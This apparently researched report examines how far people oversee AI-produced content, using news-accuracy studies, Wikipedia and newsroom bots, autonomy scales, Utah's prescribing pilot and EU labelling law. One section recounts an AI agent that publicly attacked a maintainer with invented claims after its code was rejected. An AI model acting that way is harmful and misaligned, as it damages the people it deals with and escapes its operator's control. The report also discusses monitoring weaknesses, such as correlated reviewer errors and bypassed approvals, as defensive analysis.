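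Readers might seem to oversee the AI's answers, since they are the first people to see them, know what they wanted, and can ignore an answer or ask for a source. Google encourages this view by printing "AI responses may include mistakes" under its summaries. One could argue that the reader is a gate, because a wrong answer about camping stoves does no harm until somebody acts on it.

But that gate controls only what the reader does next. The answer has already reached its audience unreviewed, and rejecting it does nothing for the next person who asks. The reader also has no duty to check, and people usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they lack the understanding that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. By contrast, a reporter who asks a chatbot for background, checks the reply and writes an article is doing agent-assisted work, because the item is the article and the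 reply is raw material for it.

Many readers don't check the sources behind AI answers. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, as quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, found that 42% of chatbot users say they always or often click through to the original news source. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure, with one in four ChatGPT users saying they click through to links. Both figures are self-reported, so they probably overstate how often people check.

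Readers who do click the links may not find support for the answer. For the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi checked Google's AI summaries for 4,326 searches, using a standard set of short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% were correct in October, with Gemini 2, and 91% in February, with Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that readers could not verify through the links rose from 37% to 56%. The linked websites did not completely support the information in those answers, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026).

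Together, these figures imply that the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44). The summaries became more reliable but harder to check. Google said the study had "serious holes", and it did not test whether ordinary search results would have served people better. Even so, readers who can confirm only two answers in five from the links are poorly equipped to oversee the summaries.

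### How often answers about the news go wrong

The largest study of AI answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding a slant that the cited source doesn't contain).

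They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and some issue, large or small, in 81%. Sourcing was the commonest serious fault (31%), ahead of accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The assistants differed widely:

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
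| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio sketch as though it were news, credited Radio France, and linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions added by broadcasters.

The rate of significant issues varied widely with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The second figure is similar to Google's error rate on short factual questions, so the two studies may conflict less than their headlines suggest.

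The 45% can include answers that are true but badly sourced, so it isn't a rate of false answers. Each question also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Most users wouldn't ask for this, and it gave the assistant another way to fail. The judges worked for organisations in dispute with AI companies over the use of their journalism. The tested models are now old, and the share of the BBC's answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the BBC's first round of research and this one.

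After publishing the study, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The same article reports that 10% of people now use chatbots for news.

Other organisations have run newer tests, mostly smaller or with a different purpose. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes ten weeks of asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods around the most sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated figures as current or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. The repetition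 matters for oversight because someone who checks an answer can't assume that the next reader will get the same one.

In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested whether AI would repeat propaganda from China, Iran and Russia. They put 30 questions with false premises to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*), which is unfortunate because people see them without choosing to consult an AI. In the same month, Full Fact (2026) found several models giving misinformation about fake images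 and false claims, even after it had published articles correcting them.

So the chatbots of 2026 are probably better than those of 2025. But none of these tests repeats the EBU's design, and they therefore don't show how far its 45% figure would have fallen.

### A bot that undoes vandalism

Software has been editing Wikipedia since 2002. ClueBot NG, which has been running since 2010, looks for vandalism on the English edition. A neural network scores each new edit, and if the score is high enough, the bot restores the previous version within seconds. Volunteers often look over recent changes, but nobody has the job of watching the bot.

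ClueBot NG's operators choose what share of good edits the bot may wrongly revert. In the bot's approval request, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a Wikipedia editor complained that it was reverting contributions made in good faith. One of its developers replied that such mistakes were inevitable. The setting at the time allowed the bot to revert 0.25% of good edits, which the developer said was generally accepted in exchange for removing more than half of all vandalism. The operators later lowered the limit to 0.1%, and the bot now catches about 40% of vandalism, according to its documentation.

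Suppose that Wikipedia receives 100,000 edits and that 7% are vandalism (an assumed figure). The two settings then give roughly these results, taking the older catch rate as 55%:

| False-positive setting | Vandalism removed | Good edits wrongly reverted | Share of reverts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 3,850 | 233 | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 2,800 | 93 | 3.2% |

The stricter setting reverts 140 fewer good edits but misses another 1,050 bad ones, which human volunteers then have to find. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one revert in 30 is still a mistake, because good edits greatly outnumber bad ones.

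Wikipedia tolerates these mistakes partly because they are easy to undo. The bot only restores text that was there before, so it can't add anything new. The page history keeps the reverted edit, and its author gets a message explaining how to report an error. The bot also usually avoids reverting the same person on the same page twice in a day, so a well-meaning editor can restore their work.

The community also examines a bot before approving it. An operator files a public request that describes the task, and any editor can object. A group of experienced volunteers can order a limited trial, review the bot's edits, and approve it for that task alone. Administrators can block a bot that causes problems. The complaint about ClueBot NG came during its second trial, when the developers could still adjust it and had to defend its error rate to the people it would affect.

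Other language editions have gone further and accepted articles written by a program. Lsjbot, created by the Swedish contributor Sverker Johansson, put facts from databases into standard sentences. By 2014 it had produced 2.7 million short articles, mainly about species and places. The English edition still lets ClueBot NG work without human approval, but it has been much less willing to accept text from language models. In March 2026 it banned their use to generate or rewrite articles, even when a person approves every word. The exceptions are copyediting one's own writing and translating from other editions.

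### Earnings reports and an earthquake from 1925

News organisations were automating simple reports long before they had language models. In 2014 the Associated Press (AP) began using software to turn companies' financial results into short articles. Journalists checked the early articles, and the AP later published them without review. The number of companies covered each quarter rose from about 300 to more than 3,000. The software filled in templates, so it could not make up a quotation or misjudge the tone.

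Automated reports could still be wrong if the software misinterpreted its data. In July 2015 an automated AP report said Netflix's share price had fallen 71% since the start of the year, although the shares had more than doubled in value. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and the software treated the lower price as a loss in value.

The *Los Angeles Times* made a similar mistake in June 2017. Its program Quakebot writes reports from earthquake alerts sent by the US Geological Survey. After one alert, the newspaper reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. Researchers had been correcting the earthquake's location in a database, and a software fault sent the record out as a new event. The newspaper deleted the report and an automated tweet. In later descriptions of Quakebot, the newspaper said an editor decides whether to publish each draft.

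Quakebot had accurately reported the alert it received. The alert was dated 2025, eight years in the future, so a one-line date check would have stopped the report. An editor might also have caught the error, since nobody in California had felt an earthquake.

### The agent that attacked a programmer

The February 2026 incident behind Ars Technica's retracted article involved a much less restricted system. An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires every new contribution to involve a person who understands the change, and it had reserved this task for human newcomers.

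The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh said the agent had searched his past work to support a charge of hypocrisy, speculated about his insecurities, and presented invented details as fact. It later published an apology.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and called the project a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own machines. It had standing instructions to look for scientific programming projects, propose improvements and blog about the work. The operator reported sending it only brief messages and usually telling it to handle maintainers' comments itself. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. The operator also released a file describing the agent's personality, which included instructions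 to have strong opinions and not to back down.

Nobody has independently confirmed this account, and the operator had a reason to play down their part. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely written the post unprompted, but could not rule out that the operator had told it to. The post was human-out-of-the-loop if the operator is telling the truth, but if the operator decided what it should say, it was an ordinary personal attack written with AI.

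Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out of the project, but it couldn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent had its own blog and needed nobody's permission to publish there. ClueBot NG can take only one kind of action, on one website, and anyone can reverse it, whereas this agent could write anything about anyone, and deleting the post would not have made people forget it. ClueBot NG's developers also had to answer complaints under names that other editors knew. Shambaugh could not find out whose agent it was until the operator chose to write.

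### Automatic checks and the errors they share

The AP's software, Quakebot and ClueBot NG also worked on tasks where a program can check fairly well whether a result is right, for example by comparing a share price with the exchange's figure. A rule that recognises an unfair account of someone's motives, or a summary that leaves out the main point, is much harder to write, so publishers of freer text often use a second AI model to review the first one's work.

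A second AI reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2). If their mistakes have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the share that both miss is 0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8.

| Correlation between the reviewers' mistakes | Errors that both miss | Wrong pages published, out of 20 |
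|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 4 |

In the last row, the second reviewer costs money and catches nothing.

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but the more accurate models also made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Using a reviewer model from a different company is therefore sensible, but the two models will still share many mistakes.

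There are several likely reasons. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so a misconception common on the internet can end up in all of them. The reviewer may also read the writer's explanation and accept it for the same reason the writer did. If the supplier's data sheet wrongly lists the raincoat as waterproof, every model that checks the page against the sheet will approve the claim.

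Giving a check different evidence can help more than giving it a different model. The date check would have caught the 1925 earthquake without using a model, and a list of recent share splits would have caught the Netflix error. The shop could compare the supplier's claim about the raincoat with a laboratory's rain test, or with the reasons customers give for returning the coat.

Shared errors can also corrupt the audit. If the shop uses the same model to write pages, review them and estimate the monthly error rate, mistakes the model can't recognise won't appear in any of the figures. The manager will see a nearly perfect record and have no reason to use the off switch. A person with access to the original evidence therefore needs to read at least some of the pages in the audit sample.

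## How autonomy rises from one mode to the next

The outdoor shop started with a copywriter who took suggestions from an AI and ended with an AI that publishes 1,000 pages a day while nobody watches. From each of the four modes to the next, people have less to do before a page goes live. But several things change between modes, and not always together, so a single scale doesn't fully describe the differences.

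### What changes between the modes

For any item, it matters who starts the work, who makes the item, who decides on publication and who can stop it. It also matters how many items one person covers. The shop could plausibly use all of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who starts it | Who makes it | Who decides on publication | Who can stop it | Items one person covers in a day | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
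| The AI spots an outdated page and a copywriter rewrites it | AI | Copywriter | Copywriter | Copywriter | 10 | Agent-assisted |
| An editor orders pages, reads each one and approves it | Editor | AI | Editor | Editor | 160 | Human-in-the-loop |
| An editor orders 1,000 pages, reads 20 and approves them all | Editor | AI | Editor | Editor | 1,000 | Human-in-the-loop |
| The AI captions a live product launch while an editor watches | Editor | AI | Nobody (automatic) | Editor | 1 broadcast | Human-on-the-loop |
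| A chatbot answers a customer's question | Customer | AI | Nobody (automatic) | Nobody assigned | None | Human-out-of-the-loop |

The figure of 10 rewritten pages is an assumption, and the 160 is how many an editor can read in eight hours at three minutes each. The AI starts the work in the least autonomous mode, while a person does so in the most autonomous. An editor who approves a whole batch covers far more than one who watches a single broadcast, even though the batch needs a signature before it goes live and the captions don't.

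Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, came to a similar view of companies that use AI to build software. Two of them had earlier published a model that ranked companies on five levels. After 18 interviews with senior practitioners, the team replaced it with eight separate dimensions, including how much authority the AI has, how well the company contains it and how people oversee it. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the AI's authority should fit the other dimensions. A higher level isn't better in itself, since too much authority creates risk and too little creates needless friction.

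### Three rival scales

Engineers have numbered the degrees of automation since Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave the best-known version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few options at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 it acts first. It always tells the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

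Parasuraman and colleagues applied these levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The shop's AI might collect supplier data at level 8 but publish pages at level 5, so a single level for the whole system would be misleading.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes autonomy by the user's role rather than the computer's. It names five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while a collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with it. A consultant gives feedback but may be unable to edit the agent's work directly. An approver deals only with problems the agent can't solve alone and with consequential actions. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

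Wulf and colleagues drew their six modes from case studies of customer-service software. Besides the modes already described, the six include a "human-in-the-process", who performs a fixed step in a largely automatic workflow. In their example, a manager approves sending out a technician and the AI arranges the rest.

The three schemes match the four modes only approximately:

| Mode | Ten levels | Feng and colleagues | Wulf and colleagues |
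|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted | 2–4 | Operator, collaborator | Human-augmented |
| Human-in-the-loop | 5 | Approver, for actions that need approval | Human-in-command; human-in-the-loop, for cases the AI passes on |
| Human-on-the-loop | 6, and 7 if someone has the job of watching | Observer, if someone has the job of watching | Human-on-the-loop |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | 8–10 | Observer, if nobody has that job | Human-out-of-the-loop |

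The consultant and the human-in-the-process have no fixed place among the four modes, because neither role specifies whether the finished item needs approval. The approver is the easiest role to misread. Feng and colleagues place it fourth of five in order of rising autonomy because the agent rarely asks for approval, but a manager who hears that an agent works at the "approver" level may expect to sign off every page.

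### A difference of degree or of kind

Baum and Laux object that numbered scales hide the difference in kind between a gate and a veto, which is the step from level 5 to level 6. They want this difference named, but they don't want to abolish the scales.

Replacing approval with a veto lets more errors through only when the editor doesn't read every page in time. An editor who reads every page during a veto window does the same work as one who approves every page, and stops the same errors. Suppose the editor reads a share *q* of the pages in time and recognises a share *d* of the errors on those pages. If pages need approval, a bad page goes live only when the editor reads it and misses the error, which has a probability of *q*(1 − *d*). If pages go live unless vetoed, a bad page goes live whenever the editor doesn't catch the error, which has a probability of 1 − *qd*. The difference is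 1 − *q*, the share of pages that nobody reads in time.

If the editor reads every page, approval and a veto let through the same errors. If the editor reads only 160 of the 1,000 pages and recognises 70% of errors, about 5% of the bad pages get through under approval and about 89% under a veto. Approval also leaves the 840 unread pages waiting, most of them good.

So the effect on readers is a matter of degree, but the rule for unread pages differs in kind. Baum and Laux have the better case for how to design a system, because the share of pages an editor reads can fall without anyone deciding that it should, such as during a sale or when an editor is out sick.

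The other two boundaries are less sharp. Agent-assisted work gradually becomes human-in-the-loop as the writer decides less of what a page says, and human-on-the-loop work becomes human-out-of-the-loop in practice if the person assigned to watch stops looking.

If autonomy means how far a system acts without needing a person to do anything, the AI is equally autonomous in the human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop modes. It publishes by default in both, and moving from the first to the second only removes the supervision. Feng and colleagues count light supervision as user involvement, so for them autonomy rises at this step too.

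### Why a better model need not have more autonomy

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy, which doesn't follow automatically from its capability (how well it does the task). A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A simple program can have a lot of autonomy, as with Lsjbot, which produced millions of Wikipedia articles despite being far less capable than a current AI model.

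*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes it a kind of capability. That definition suits researchers who want to compare agents. Publishers benefit more from separating autonomy from capability, because a better model may still need approval. Whether it does also depends on how much harm its remaining errors would do. Wulf and colleagues, for example, would leave people out of the loop only for very low-risk tasks, and only if the system is more than 95% accurate. At exactly 95% accuracy, the shop would publish 50 wrong pages a day.

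Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised without doing much harm. The shop therefore has another way to limit risk: it can let the AI write without interruption but withhold the login to the publishing system.

However, their proposed test of autonomy blurs the distinction they draw. A tester runs the agent alone, then gradually adds human help until it passes a set of tasks, and the least help it needs determines its level. One agent may need a person because it can't do the work, and another because its developer made it wait for permission, yet the test could give both the same level.

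### Several modes in one pipeline

Because developers can set autonomy separately for each action, one product page can pass through several modes. At the shop, the AI might choose, without anyone watching, which pages to rewrite. An editor approves any safety warnings and the plan for the raincoat page, and the descriptive text goes live unless the editor objects. The AI then translates the page into six languages that nobody at the shop reads. The shop could truthfully say that a person approves its safety warnings, even though nobody has checked the translated warnings its French customers read.

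The shop should therefore record a mode for each step and each published version. An approval doesn't cover a later translation or make up for an earlier step that no one checked, such as the AI choosing the wrong data sheet.

The mode can also vary from item to item. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* describes a 2025 experiment in which an AI wrote messages for people under three settings. It needed approval for every message, for none, or only for those in which it detected potentially sensitive information. The last setting saves effort, but if the AI misses something sensitive, the message goes out without approval.

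People may also be closely involved in setting up a system but absent when it runs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents, describes business products whose users choose the triggers, actions and limits by hand. Once switched on, six of these agents often work at the upper three of Feng and colleagues' levels, reacting to an event such as a new email with no one involved in the task. A demonstration of the set-up screen could easily lead a buyer to overestimate how much control people have later.

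### How users come to check less

An organisation can move towards more autonomy without deciding to. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that if approvals are a formality, an agent's real autonomy is higher than its stated level. The agent still has to wait for a person to click, even if the click is routine, but the practical point is sound. The paper recommends checking it with evidence such as how long each approval takes and how often reviewers edit or reject.

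The most detailed data on such changes come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, which at the time asked by default for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts to when it stops.)

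Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. The higher interruption rate suggests that many of them are still watching, but it doesn't show that they catch the errors that matter. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience changed them.

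*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working. Much more often, they let it finish and then asked for a correction, as they did after about 46% of prompts. This was true even when users left all the code to the agent. Programmers can often wait until the end of a turn to correct the work because the code isn't yet in use. If a content agent publishes at the end of its turn, any mistakes are already public by then.

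Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. But in *SWE-chat* it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The two studies covered different samples and periods, so neither result is conclusive, but a publisher shouldn't count on an agent to ask whenever it is unsure.

Many users also turn off approval requests. In its August 2026 article, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In October, Anthropic announced that its automated check, already the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, would also become the default in most of its Claude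 apps. A software update could therefore change a team's mode of oversight without the team ever having discussed it. The shop should check the approval settings after every update to its publishing tools.

### A survey that reports a sharp drop

Evidence about whole organisations is weaker. JumpCloud's *New Study* (2026) announced in July that most organisations had "abandoned" human oversight of AI. It reported that the share requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share allowing such actions with no human review rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud sells software for controlling AI agents, and the announcement promotes it.

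The figures come from JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who's Governing Them?*, a survey of 800 IT leaders in the United States and Britain. It also found that 44% now use "automated review after the fact". So three quarters of organisations don't require prior review, but only about a quarter report having no review at all. Most of those that don't require prior review can't have dropped it in those six months, because 60% of organisations didn't require it at the start.

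The earlier results appear in JumpCloud's *The Agentic IAM Pulse Report* (2026), which is based on a survey of 261 people. In it, 48% of organisations still testing agents required prior approval, compared with 42% of those using them for low-risk work and 29% of those using them for critical work. Weighting these by the size of each group gives the 40% baseline. But the same report puts "human-in-the-loop approvals" at 52% in the United States and 64% in Britain. Both are well above 40%, presumably because they come from a differently worded question.

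The fall of 15 percentage points is too large to be sampling error alone. However, JumpCloud says that the wording, answer options and mix of respondents differed between the surveys, and that readers should treat the trend as "directional". The later survey included only organisations that mainly use Google's office software. The surveys also asked about IT systems, where a high-risk action might be giving someone access to payroll. They provide modest evidence that companies are checking less beforehand, but little evidence about publishers.

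### Longer runs leave more to review

Approval becomes harder as agents take on bigger tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the size of task a model can handle by its "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks. It is doubling about every 3.6 months.

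If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a one-hour task needs six minutes of review and a 27-hour task needs 2.7 hours. If task length doubled every 3.6 months, review time would grow about tenfold in a year. The one-tenth ratio is an assumption, and METR's tasks are largely software, but the problem carries over to content. For the shop's AI, a longer task might mean rebuilding the whole winter catalogue from one request rather than writing one raincoat page. The page titles, size guides and advertisements would all depend on the AI's early choices, and an editor would have to either spend days reading the catalogue or approve most of it unread.

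The horizon also marks the length at which a model fails half the time, so work of that length needs careful review. The shop could divide the catalogue into stages and have the editor approve the early choices before the AI builds on them. In practice, most people still give agents short jobs. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and that even the longest one in a thousand lasted about 45 minutes in early January 2026. (These are running times, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's human working times.)

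### Utah's staged pilot

Utah is trying a more deliberate way to reduce human checks. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a visit to a doctor. As Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

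The pilot's stages correspond closely to the modes, although they cover prescriptions rather than content. The doctor is in the loop for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the doctor is on the loop if they can correct a prescription soon enough to help that patient. After that, nobody is assigned to review most prescriptions, so the pilot is largely human-out-of-the-loop, with an audit.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions, instead counts cases separately for each class of drug. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Separate counts are sensible because a good record with one kind of drug is little evidence about another. The shop could likewise count raincoats and camping stoves separately. Despite these staged checks, 11 of the 14 members of the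 state's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot in April 2026. DOPL and OAIP (2026), the state's licensing division and AI policy office, replied the next day.

### What 100 clean cases show

Suppose the doctor finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. The rule of three estimates how high the true error rate could still plausibly be. If that rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* cases with no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

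For 100 cases, this means a rate below 3%. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 cases are too few to show that. At the shop, a rate just under 3% would still mean almost 30 wrong pages a day.

The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If they recognise only a share *d*, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*):

| Cases in which the reviewer found no error | Reviewer recognises every error | Recognises 70% | Recognises 30% |
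|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Below 3% | Below 4.3% | Below 10% |
| 250 | Below 1.2% | Below 1.7% | Below 4% |
| 500 | Below 0.6% | Below 0.9% | Below 2% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.14% | Below 0.33% |

An inattentive reviewer makes a system look ready for more autonomy, because the errors they miss count as error-free cases. A shop should therefore test its editors with planted errors before relying on their review record.

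The cases must also be independent and resemble future ones. The AI may get 100 raincoats from one supplier all right or all wrong for the same reason, so the shop learns much less from them than from 100 varied products. Repeating the test until the AI passes also weakens the result. If 2% of pages are wrong, a batch of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no errors. A manager who keeps testing new batches has about an even chance of finding a clean one within five attempts, even though the AI hasn't improved.

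### When to move back

A plan for reducing checks should also list the reasons to restore them. One is a serious error, such as stating on a page that a camping stove is safe inside a tent. Another is a change to the model, its instructions or the kind of product it covers, because the old record describes a different system. Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, which developers would have to renew whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Checks should also return if oversight itself fails, for example if editors start missing planted errors or nobody carries out the monthly audit.

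For smaller errors, the shop needs a numerical limit that balances missed problems against false alarms. Suppose it checks 50 random pages a week and normally finds errors on 1% of pages. If a single error in the sample brings back approval, the shop has a 92% chance of catching a rise to 5% in the first week, but it will also bring back approval in about 39% of normal weeks. Waiting for two errors cuts those false alarms to 9% of normal weeks but lowers the chance of catching the rise in the first week to 72%. The one-error limit makes sense for stoves, though a limit of two may be enough for socks.

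Software can make some of these moves without waiting for a manager. The automatic mode in Anthropic's Claude Code returns to manual approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent can't make progress. The shop could do something similar with drafts that repeatedly fail their checks.

Restoring approval also takes people. If the shop has kept one editor for 1,000 pages a day, it can't quickly find staff for the 50 hours of work that a full review takes. It could require approval only for the affected products, publish fewer pages, or put the old pages back while it looks for the fault. In each case, somebody has to be able to stop the AI quickly, but in JumpCloud's earlier survey 55% of organisations had no central off switch for their agents.

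## What law and editorial duty require of the human

Publishers can choose any of the four modes, but legislators, courts and unions attach consequences to the choice. They usually ask whether someone examined the text, who wrote it, or who is responsible for it, rather than whether a person was in or on the loop. The same item can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

### When EU law requires a label

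Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, an organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose the use of AI. It is exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the rule's starting date as 2 August 2026, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood confirms that it is now in force. A recent amendment gave makers of existing AI systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it did not delay the labelling of text. An article that AI wrote in July needs a label if it was published in September, but not if it was published in July. Fines can reach €15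 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

The European Commission interprets "public interest" broadly. Its examples include a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. Product descriptions fall outside the rule unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The outdoor shop therefore needn't label a page about the raincoat's colour and fit, but it may have to label one that explains where it is safe to light a camping stove. A chatbot's news summary doesn't count as published if only the person who asked for it can see it.

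The exception for human review covers only text. A deep fake is an AI-made image, recording or video that could pass for a real person, place or event. A picture editor must label a deep fake even after examining it closely and approving it. The notice can be less intrusive if the work is evidently artistic or satirical.

### What counts as review

The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds and exercises that authority in practice. Spell-checking, automated review, a written editorial policy and cursory approval do not meet these requirements.

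So having a human in the loop is not enough to avoid the label. An editor who reads only a sample before approving a batch has approved the other articles without reviewing them. The definition comes close to two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight: understanding and the power to change the outcome. It helps less with attention because it doesn't specify how long a proper review takes.

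On-the-loop checking usually comes too late to exempt an article from labelling. The label must be there when a reader first sees the text, and an editor who checks an article an hour after publication has not reviewed it for the people who read it in that hour. It is less clear whether a veto window is enough. An editor who reads an article during the window, checks its facts and lets it be published has arguably reviewed it, because Article 50(4) requires a process of review but not explicit approval. But articles the editor never reached don't qualify. The guidelines don't cover veto windows, and they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A cautious publisher would label everything by default and remove the label only from articles that somebody has checked.

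On this reading, Bloomberg's AI summaries would not be exempt merely because its journalists can remove them. Redazione Zero, the Italian site whose AI verifiers can block an article, could not rely on those verifiers to qualify for the exception either. The exception also lapses if AI makes substantive changes after an editor has signed off. An AI translation of an approved article needs its own human review or a label.

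In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that companies can sign to help demonstrate compliance. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, about 190 organisations had signed by 31 July. News organisations that already follow professional standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories that want to use the exception must have a policy for review before publication, name whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and procedures involved. They don't have to document the review of each text, which saves a lot of paperwork but will make it hard for a regulator to tell a careful review from a 29-second approval.

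### Two provisions that seldom apply

Two other European provisions don't require a human in the loop for all AI work, though people often cite them as if they did. One is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. "High-risk" refers to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Writing tools rarely qualify, although a system intended to influence how people vote can. Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, so a human on the loop may be enough.

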